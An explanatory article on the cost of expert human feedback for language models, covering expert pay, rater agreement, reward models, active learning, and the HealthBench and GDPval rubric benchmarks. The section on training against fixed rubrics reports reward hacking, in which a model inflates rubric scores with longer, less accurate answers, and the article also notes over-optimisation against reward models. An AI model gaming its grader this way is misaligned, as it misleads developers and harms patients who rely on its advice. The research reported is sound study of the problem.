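# Expensive Human Feedback in Complex Settings: Combining Expert Judgements, Cheap Signals and Active Learning

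## Why careful judgements are expensive when cases differ in many ways

Human feedback is information that people give to a machine learning system about the quality of its outputs. Developers of language models use it to train a model towards outputs that people judge to be good, and to check whether a finished model is good enough to release. Feedback costs almost nothing when anyone can see at a glance whether an output is right. But only a qualified person can assess a legal brief or a treatment plan, and she may need an hour to do it. An *expert judgement* is a careful assessment of one particular case by a person qualified to make it. Developers want their systems to meet the standard of these judgements, but they can rarely afford as many as they would like.

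Developers have two main ways to get more from a limited supply of expert judgements. They can use a *proxy signal*, a cheaper measurement that correlates with the expert judgement but can be wrong, such as a quick guess, a user's click or another model's output. They can also use *active learning*, in which the learner selects the cases for people to label instead of sampling them at random. How much either can save depends on why the judgements are expensive.

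In one task, OpenAI asked holders of biology doctorates to summarise the laboratory methods for measuring how variants of regulatory DNA affect gene expression, and to recommend one for a budget under $50,000. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions of this kind. Each question took about two hours on average, so one answer cost about $200.

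Those experts wrote answers. Judging an answer that already exists usually goes faster, but the same four quantities determine the bill:

cost = cases × hours per case × hourly rate × raters per case

Suppose a developer wants expert judgements on 100,000 cases, each judgement takes 30 minutes, and experts are paid $100 an hour. With one expert per case, this costs 100,000 × 0.5 hours × $100 an hour, or $5 million. With three experts per case, it costs $15 million. Even with one expert per case, the judgements take 50,000 hours, about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

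### What experts earn

The assumed $100 is close to what recruiters offer. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported rates of $100 an hour or more for professionals who review AI-generated work, demonstrate how they approach a problem or evaluate a model's responses. Many of the published figures concern Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires such people for AI laboratories. In January 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) cited Mercor's website for an average of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day. By September the website gave $111 an hour and more than $4 million a day, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS. The hourly figure rose 29% in eight months, though the mix of jobs may also have changed.

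Pay varies widely around the average. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors were in some cases paid hundreds of dollars an hour. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 and that a competitor, Surge AI, offered as much as $1,000 for the expertise of startup chief executives and venture capital partners. Rates for particular professions in 2026 come from Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays later Bloomberg reporting.

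| Who | Dollars per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologists | up to 250 | Mint |
| Physicians generally | 110 to 250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Finance experts | 60 to 180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers generally | 60 to 150 | Dagens PS |
| Poets | up to 150 | Mint |
| Software engineers | up to 120 | PYMNTS |
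| Video editor | up to 45 | Mint |
| AI trainers of all kinds, average | 31 | Dagens PS |

At the civil rights attorneys' rate the $5 million project costs $20 million. At the average trainer's rate it costs $1.55 million.

Most of these are advertised rates, and many workers receive less, as Dagens PS noted. The rates probably understate what developers pay, since the platform takes a share. Payments of $4 million a day come to about $1.5 billion a year, and Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. If both figures are right, clients pay at least a third more than the experts receive. Supervision adds to the cost, because a developer has to make sure that the experts make the judgements themselves. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique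 the AI.

Money also can't always buy more expert judgements right away. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, estimated that the laboratories' demand was three to four times what his company could supply.

### When experts disagree

The number of raters per case is in the formula because one expert's verdict may differ from the next expert's. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

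κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians read the same 100 answers and each calls 80 of them acceptable. They both accept 70 and both reject 10, so they agree on 80 cases and p_o is 0.80. Two people who each accept 80% at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the cases. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each physician had accepted only half of the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa's sensitivity to the acceptance rate matters in safety work, where bad outputs are rare and raw agreement is high almost by default.

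Adding raters to the same case brings diminishing returns. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. The developer pays three times as much to cut the error rate from 20% to about 10%, and five times as much to cut it to about 6%. The money would often be better spent on judging new cases. These figures also tend to overstate the benefit of extra raters, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

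### Labels that fit only one system

A developer could accept a high price per label if the labels could be reused. In image classification, one set of labelled pictures can train any number of models. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described two situations in which labels can't be reused this way. In the first, people evaluate what the system produced, and the range of possible outputs is so large that another system would have produced something else. In the second, the system acts in a complex environment and changes it, so different systems face different situations.

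His running example is a question-answering system, which a developer could train on a database of questions with human-written answers. This training gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. It also teaches the system to answer as people do, so it won't learn to admit that it doesn't know a fact any person would know, or to outperform its reviewers on questions that are easy for it. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both problems, but each score is then a judgement about one answer from one system.

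Researchers call the system in training a *policy*, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs. As training changes the policy, it starts to give answers that no one has scored. The developer then needs *on-policy feedback*, meaning judgements of outputs from the current version. If the developer in the example above renews all 100,000 judgements at five points during training, the cost rises from $5 million to $25 million, and the next system will need a completely new set.

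This is the worst case, and the problem is often milder in practice. Developers do train on fixed sets of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) mentions zephyr-7b-beta, an open language model fine-tuned on about 62,000 examples. Old labels keep some of their value because much of what makes an answer good or bad stays the same from one model to the next. But they cannot cover errors that only the newer model makes, and a model trained hard towards high scores is likely to make such errors.

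### What the number of features does

The other reason so many cases need judging is that they differ in many ways. In a *high-dimensional context*, the correct judgement depends on many features at once, so few cases closely resemble one another. For example, the right answer to a medical question put to a chatbot may depend on the patient's age, pregnancy, kidney function, each of several drugs, the distance to the nearest hospital, and whether the person asking is a nurse or a frightened parent. Physicians have even written a separate rubric, a list of grading criteria, for each conversation.

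Twenty yes-or-no features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Spending half an hour judging each one, at $100 an hour, would cost about $52 million. A learner can generalise from labelled combinations to unlabelled ones, so no developer would pay to label them all. The number of labels it needs varies enormously, depending on how regular the experts' judgements are.

In the simplest case, each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the score. The learner then has to find one weight per feature, so the number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to d, the number of features. At ten labels per weight, for example, twenty features require 200 labels, which cost $10,000. Expert judgement is seldom this simple. Kidney disease matters for one drug and hardly at all for another, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that difference.

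Learning is especially hard when the learner can assume only that similar cases deserve similar scores. Mathematicians call a function *Lipschitz* if its value never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. To learn an arbitrary Lipschitz function to a typical error of ε, the learner can divide the space of cases into cells of width about ε and estimate the average score in each one. With d features that each run from 0 to 1, there are about (1/ε)^d cells. Experts' scores are noisy, and averaging that noise down to ε takes about 1/ε² labels per cell, so the total is about ε^−(2+d) labels. For an error of 0.1, that is 1,000 labels with one feature, 10,000 with two, and a trillion with ten. No method can avoid this growth, because a function that is only known to be Lipschitz can vary differently in every cell.

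The standard reply is that nobody starts from raw features any more. A language model is trained on a great deal of text before any expert sees its answers, and it turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers that already captures much of the relevant structure. A simple rule applied to those numbers may then be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the length of these lists as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

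The case of zephyr-7b-beta gives the reply some support. The model builds on Mistral 7B, whose representation has 4,096 numbers, so its 62,000 training examples come to about 15 per number. That is about what one would expect for a rule that is close to linear, while under the Lipschitz formula with d = 4,096 the training could not have worked at all. The comparison is rough, since fine-tuning adjusts the whole network and not only a final layer of weights. Pretraining also makes a distinction easy to learn only if people often draw it in writing, but experts are most useful on distinctions that they make in practice and seldom write down. For those distinctions, the effective number of features may not have fallen by much.

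### Reward models and comparisons

People cannot score every output that training generates, so developers train a *reward model* on a limited number of human judgements and use it to score outputs as often as training requires. Christiano proposed the same arrangement in the Arbital essay, calling the model an evaluator, which would train in parallel with the system it evaluates.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. Christiano also pointed out that reviewers would have to keep adjusting an absolute scale as a system improves, but can compare two responses in the same way throughout.

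To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a reward model's score for a single response has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues set out, the score is a weighted sum of the features in the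 model's representation, and training is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

Liu and colleagues describe a version of the formula that multiplies the difference in scores by a number β for each annotator. With a 1-point lead, an annotator whose β is 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one whose β is 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. When the two responses are close in quality, the information in one comparison grows with the square of β, so one comparison from an annotator with twice the β is worth about four from the other. By this estimate, an expert at Mercor's average of $111 an hour, working at the same speed, is better value than the average trainer at $31 once her β is about 1.9 times his. The calculation treats the cheaper annotator's mistakes as random. If he consistently prefers a confident wrong answer to a cautious right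 one, collecting more of his comparisons won't correct the error.

A reward model is a proxy for expert judgement, and the policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses. This leads to *over-optimisation*, in which the reward score keeps rising after expert ratings have begun to fall. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model they started from, which slows the policy's drift but does not correct the scores.

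### Choosing the cases to label

Reward models make each judgement more useful. Active learning is meant to reduce the number of judgements needed, and in the best case the reduction is large.

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each case, such as the severity of a post, and experts accept everything below some threshold and reject everything above it. If a learner looks for the threshold by labelling cases at random, the gap between the highest accepted case and the lowest rejected one shrinks roughly as 1/n after n labels, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels. A learner that chooses its cases can start in the middle of the range. If the expert accepts that case, the threshold lies in the upper half, and the learner next asks about the middle of that half. Each answer halves the remaining range, so the error falls as 2^−n, and ten labels bring it below 0.001. At $50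 a judgement, the labels cost $500 instead of $50,000. MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* illustrate the same contrast with about 6 chosen labels against close to 100 random ones.

The example depends on two conditions that real problems often break: the experts make no mistakes, and the cases lie along a line.

The first problem is that experts make mistakes. One wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half, so the learner has to ask several experts at each step. If each of them errs independently with probability p, the number of repetitions grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)². An error rate of 10% adds little, but when experts split 55 to 45, each step needs about 64 times as many labels as it does at 10%. The search also moves quickly to the cases nearest the threshold, where experts are most likely to split.

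The geometry of the problem can slow learning just as much. In 2005 the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta gave an example with only two features. Cases lie evenly around a circle, and the correct rule is a straight line that cuts off a small arc of them as unacceptable. If the arc holds one case in 1,000, the expert will keep answering "acceptable", which does not help locate the arc. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels to find an unacceptable case, about as many as with random sampling. After that, halving works again, and finding the edges of the arc takes only a few more questions. Rare failures of an AI system are much like this, so a proxy signal that points to a few suspicious cases can be more useful to an active learner than its accuracy suggests.

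In 2007 Steve Hanneke, another theorist of active learning, introduced the *disagreement coefficient*, a number that distinguishes the line from the circle. It is based on all the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of cases. The share of cases on which any of those rules disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio. For a threshold on a line it is 2, because thresholds close to the best one disagree only in a narrow band on either side of it. On the circle a small arc might be anywhere, so rules that are each nearly identical to the best one together disagree about almost every case, and the coefficient grows as 1/r. Guarantees for active learning get worse as the coefficient grows.

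In the same theory, noise sets a minimum error rate. Suppose that even the best available rule disagrees with the experts' labels on a share ν of cases, and the developer will accept an error of ν + ε. Leaving aside constants and the number of features, random sampling needs on the order of ν/ε² labels, and an active learner with a small disagreement coefficient needs on the order of ν²/ε². With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, random sampling needs roughly 1,000 labels and the active learner roughly 100. This tenfold saving is well worth having, but it stays tenfold however much accuracy the developer demands, whereas in the noiseless threshold problem the advantage grows without limit.

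### A bound for comparisons

Ji and colleagues worked out a guarantee of this kind for the pairwise comparisons that train language models. In each round of their setting a prompt arrives and the learner picks two responses. It then measures how far the difference between their features lies outside what earlier comparisons have covered. Only if this uncertainty exceeds a set threshold does the learner ask a person which response is better. Otherwise it carries on without asking. Their theorem states that, with high probability, the number of questions is at most

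Õ(d²/Δ²)

Here d is the number of features in the representation, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Δ is the smallest gap, over all prompts, between the score of the best response and the score of any lower-scoring response. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so a system can answer prompts indefinitely while the total number of questions it asks people stays below a fixed limit. An earlier bound, by Sekhari and colleagues, had an extra factor of A³, where A is the number of possible responses. A is astronomically large for free text, so removing this factor greatly lowers the bound.

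With 20 features and a gap of 0.1, d²/Δ² is 40,000. Doubling the number of features or halving the gap multiplies it by four. These figures show how the ceiling scales but don't predict what a project would need. The learner also has to know Δ beforehand or find a workable value by trial. If two responses to some prompt are nearly tied for best, Δ is close to zero and the ceiling is too high to be useful. In that case the theory probably overstates the difficulty, since a developer loses almost nothing by choosing the slightly worse response.

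In the practical version of the method, the learner asks for a label where the model is uncertain and trains on the model's own prediction where it is confident. On the data for zephyr-7b-beta, Ji and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training with about half as many queries, and came out 0.35% ahead on one collection of benchmarks. Halving the queries would save $2.5 million in the opening example, but it is far short of the hundredfold reduction in the example of the line. The labels also came from an existing dataset, so the experiment involved no waiting for experts and no new disagreements among them. Many studies similarly test new methods on simulated feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that one reason is the difficulty of collecting feedback from people, which includes interface design, delays and unreliable answers.

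### Three selection rules

An active learner ranks unlabelled cases with a formula called its *selection rule*. The most common kind ranks them by the model's uncertainty, as the method of Ji and colleagues does. The MIT notes give entropy, −Σ p log p, as the usual score for a model that assigns probabilities to categories. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. With two categories, a 50–50 prediction scores 0.69 and a 95–5 prediction scores 0.20, so the learner sends the first case to the expert.

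The weakness of this rule is that a model can be at 50–50 for two different reasons. It may lack relevant examples, in which case a label will improve it, or experts themselves may be evenly split, in which case a $50 label is close to a coin toss. Disagreement within a committee of models can help distinguish the two. The developer trains several models on the same labels, with different starting points or different subsets of the data, and asks experts about the cases on which the models' predictions differ. If three models give a response probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95% of being acceptable, their average is 50%, and more labels should settle the matter. If all three give 50%, the average is the same, but the predictions do not differ, so the committee rule passes over the case. Training every member of the committee takes more computing than training one model. The members can also all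 be confidently wrong about the same case, and then neither rule will send it to an expert.

The third rule selects for diversity. It matters most when the learner requests labels in batches, which is nearly always necessary because a judgement takes half an hour and retraining a large model takes even longer. The highest-scoring cases in a batch may all be nearly identical, in which case the developer pays for a hundred labels and gets roughly one label's worth of information. One remedy in the MIT notes, the greedy k-centres method, chooses a small set of cases to label so that every unlabelled case is close to a labelled one. Used alone, it uses expert time on unusual cases that rarely occur in practice, so developers tend to combine it with an uncertainty score. It also needs too many labels when cases differ in many ways. Covering a space of twenty independent features closely would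 take almost as many labels as there are combinations, so the method depends on a pretrained representation that puts cases close together when an expert would treat them alike.

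## Physicians writing separate grading criteria for each medical conversation

A score for one answer loses most of its value once the system gives a different answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests the health advice that language models give. For each of its 5,000 conversations, OpenAI asked physicians to write a rubric that applies to any answer. Each criterion in the rubric carries points, and a language model checks each new answer against it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part and that the rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

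### Why one checklist would not do

A single checklist of good medical advice would have cost far less than separate criteria, but most of its items would be right in some conversations and wrong in others. For example, asking about other symptoms is sensible when someone mentions a vague stomach ache, but it delays the call for an ambulance when someone describes crushing chest pain.

HealthBench's seven themes cover the main ways conversations differ. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) lists them as emergency referrals, missing context, uncertainty, the user's level of expertise, local conditions, the right depth of response, and tasks with health data. The criteria for a particular conversation may name facts the answer should include or jargon it should avoid (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*,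 2025).

HealthBench also includes something like a general checklist of 34 "consensus criteria", which physicians agreed on and which recur across many conversations. These cover a few important behaviours, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, and the criteria written for each conversation supply the medical detail.

### From a conversation to a score

OpenAI generated some of the conversations with language models, took others from people's attempts to make a model fail, and selected for difficulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example that reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The parent has left out the most important fact, the baby's age. A fever needs urgent care at three weeks but usually not at eleven months.

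The physician turns this kind of knowledge into criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one that takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The score for an answer is

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

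The rubric below is invented to show the arithmetic. The positive points add up to 30.

| Invented criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer | Answer with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical care at once | +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Asks how old the baby is | +8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
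| Explains how to take the temperature | +4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests frequent feeds | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children | −9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Score | | 18/30 = 60% | 20/30 = 67% | 21/30 = 70% |

Most physicians would probably prefer the short answer, which has the lowest score. Better weights would fix this table, but enough small merits can outweigh a serious fault in any sum of points.

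The fourteen clinicians who contributed to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) followed rules for writing criteria that someone else could apply. Each criterion described one behaviour, because a grader can't clearly mark "asks the age and lists danger signs" as met or unmet when the answer does only one. They also never scored the same medical claim twice, and independent reviewers settled disputes.

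A rubric can follow all these rules and still fail to reflect its author's judgement. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test for this, which clinicians used on Hyperscribe, an AI tool that writes notes of medical visits. The clinician reads the transcript and the patient's history, compares three to five notes from different versions of the tool, and marks the best and the worst before writing the criteria. A model then applies the criteria to those two notes in three separate runs, and the rubric should rank the clinician's favourite higher. The test takes little effort and catches rubrics that entirely miss what the clinician values, but it is weaker evidence that a rubric can separate two good notes.

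### What the reuse saves

Agnoli and colleagues, whose coders had no clinical training, used the physicians' criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026 they sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and collected the summaries. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that also grades HealthBench, checked 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria. At one minute per verdict, people would have needed about 690 hours. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% on accuracy and only 21.6% on completeness.

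The cost of writing a rubric is less certain. In the Hyperscribe project, clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). At that pace, 5,000 rubrics would take 1,500 hours, or $300,000 at $200 an hour. If a physician could instead read and score an answer in six minutes, writing a rubric would save time once a conversation had four or more answers to score. A developer testing twenty versions of a model on every conversation would need 10,000 hours of direct scoring, which would cost $2 million. HealthBench's rubrics may have taken more or less time than Hyperscribe's, but they would still save money even if the 18-minute estimate were fairly far off.

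Experts still have work to do after they write the first rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes new rubrics and criteria. At six minutes each, those reviews would take 70,000 hours. OpenAI seems to have bought more expert hours because rubrics make each hour more useful.

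### Agreement between the grader and physicians

The saving is real only if the model's verdicts resemble a physician's. To check this, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. Each verdict records whether an answer meets a criterion, and usually two physicians judged the same case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the grader.

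F1 combines two shares. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician also gave, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader reproduced. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The average matters because physicians gave "met" in 77% of verdicts. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

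Agnoli and colleagues repeated the measurement on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. One likely reason for the model's small lead is that its grades are close to the average opinion, while two physicians can differ from that average in opposite directions. The grader is about as good as a second physician, but this is a modest standard because physicians often disagree. They split on 22.5% of the cases, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of a little under 0.4 given how often they answer "met".

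All these verdicts concern the 34 consensus criteria, so the check did not directly test the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Those may be easier to grade, since "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" leaves less room for opinion than "communicates uncertainty appropriately".

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' general strictness explain 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the particular case, so replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians would change little. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Filling in the missing details would reduce disagreement somewhat,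 but it would spoil the conversations that test whether a model notices missing details.

If an active learning system could predict which cases physicians will split on, it could send only those to a third physician. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict this from the text, with almost no success. They measured how often a predictor ranks a split case above a unanimous one, where guessing gives 50%. A predictor using simple features such as length scored 58%, and one using a numerical representation of the full text scored 48.5%.

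### Comparing finished work in GDPval

OpenAI used its experts differently in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work from 44 occupations. Its 1,320 tasks include preparing legal documents, slide decks and engineering designs. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience built the tasks from their own work. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert in the same occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional, and ranks the pieces.

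Experts can compare two pieces of work without a list of criteria, so they can mark down a cluttered slide or a misleading chart even if nobody thought of it beforehand. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts often considered structure, style and format in their verdicts. But each comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median US wages. OpenAI took three outputs per task from each model and had three experts judge each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Even at one hour each, that is close to 2,000 hours, and the next model requires another 2,000 because only the human professional's work can be reused.

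To reduce this cost, OpenAI built an automated grader that makes the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if it favors the model's work, 0 if it favors the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Average agreement was 71% between two experts and 66% between the automated grader and an expert. A coin toss would score 50%, so the grader's improvement over chance was about three-quarters as large as a second expert's.

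The grader's agreement with experts varied with the model being graded. The grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own outputs. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least useful to a developer who wants to know whether the newest model is better than the last one. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as a lack of internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

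### Results since 2025

In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) discussed a win rate of 70.9% by December of that year. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, now runs an adapted version that ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would lose about 56% of comparisons to Sol. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 against Sol's 45.

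HealthBench has a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, from April 2026. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were actively looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores:

| Who answered | Score |
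|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Physicians, oddly, earn fewer than half of the points on a test that physicians designed. Whoever writes a rubric lists everything they would like to see, and a practising doctor may write a short answer that omits much of it and still serves the patient well. This probably explains part of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. In a separate OpenAI comparison, a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those written by physicians on accuracy and helpfulness as well as completeness. Independent researchers have not yet confirmed that result.

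### What the criteria leave out

A specific criterion can penalise a mistake only if the physician who wrote it anticipated that mistake. Physicians often foresee the mistakes that matter. Some of their rubrics include a criterion against a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, and 22.2% of the Google summaries that Agnoli and colleagues checked against such a rubric contained the claim. Nobody knows how many contained harmful claims that aren't in any rubric. HealthBench has a general criterion against factual errors, but the grading model must spot the error itself, so the verdict depends on the model's medical knowledge instead of the physician's.

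*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured these gaps by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the rubric score changed. Adding a needless, high-risk medical test raised the score by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, and naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised it by 7.3.

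Some knowledge is also hard to write down as criteria. Clinicians on the Hyperscribe project complained that the rubrics were too generic for some situations, and one felt that parts of the scoring meant looking for differences that didn't matter.

### Training against a fixed rubric

These faults do limited harm in a test. If the grader's errors are random, they mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, and a model that has never seen the rubrics can't have learned to exploit what they omit. The faults matter more in training, which reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers the grader mistakenly scored too high.

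Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model against medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models whether the small model had really met the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end of training. The small model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a clear case of over-optimisation.

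The grader made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or was on the right topic but made a different claim. The rule of one behaviour per criterion should prevent many mistakes of the first kind. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made about one-seventh as many mistakes, and the share of false credits did not rise, staying between 15% and 21%.

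The stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubrics still preferred the trained model, but judges who saw only the answers preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists this kind of split between rubric scores and people's preferences as one warning sign that a model is satisfying the wording of its criteria but missing their meaning.

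Much of the damage seems to come from adding up the points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while its score on the consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Forcing the model to write 42% less barely helped, so length was more a symptom than the cause. OpenAI has since begun to penalise long answers when it tests its newest models on HealthBench.

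Both training experiments used rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, so rubrics written by physicians might hold up better. They would still have the weakness shown in the invented table above if developers simply add up the points. Developers can also rewrite the rubric as the model changes, which requires new expert work during training.

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* requires no new medical knowledge. A language model sorts the existing criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also gets a failure clause, for example that the answer must not delay urgent care. With this scoring, the trained model reached 35.0 on the conversation-specific criteria and 36.8 on the consensus criteria. The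 consensus score is almost 11 points higher than with simple addition, but still 17 points below the model's score before any training.

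## Using quick judgements to predict careful ones

The physicians' rubrics save expert time by making each careful judgement reusable. A developer can also save time by asking for quick judgements. Someone who needs an hour to check a claim can usually say within half a minute whether she believes it, so 120 such guesses take no longer than one full check. These guesses are useful as a proxy signal if a learner can estimate, from a small number of careful judgements, how well quick judgements predict careful ones.

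### A ladder of labels

In a February 2016 post, Christiano described a way to use quick judgements to predict careful ones. Each case may have several labels, some more expensive than others, and fewer cases have the more expensive ones. In his example, the labels are people's answers to a question after increasingly long reflection.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions. People answer all of them after a minute, 1,000 of them again after an hour, and 100 of them again after an eight-hour working day. This takes nearly 2,000 hours, whereas a day's reflection on every question would take 80,000. To forecast the day-long answer to a new question, the developer trains three predictors, starting with the best informed:

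- The one-hour predictor sees a question with its one-minute and one-hour answers. It learns to forecast the day-long answer from the 100 questions that have one.
- The one-minute predictor sees a question with its one-minute answer. It learns from 1,000 questions to forecast what the one-hour predictor would say.
- The question-only predictor learns from all 10,000 questions to forecast what the one-minute predictor would say. It needs no human answer, so the developer can use it on new questions.

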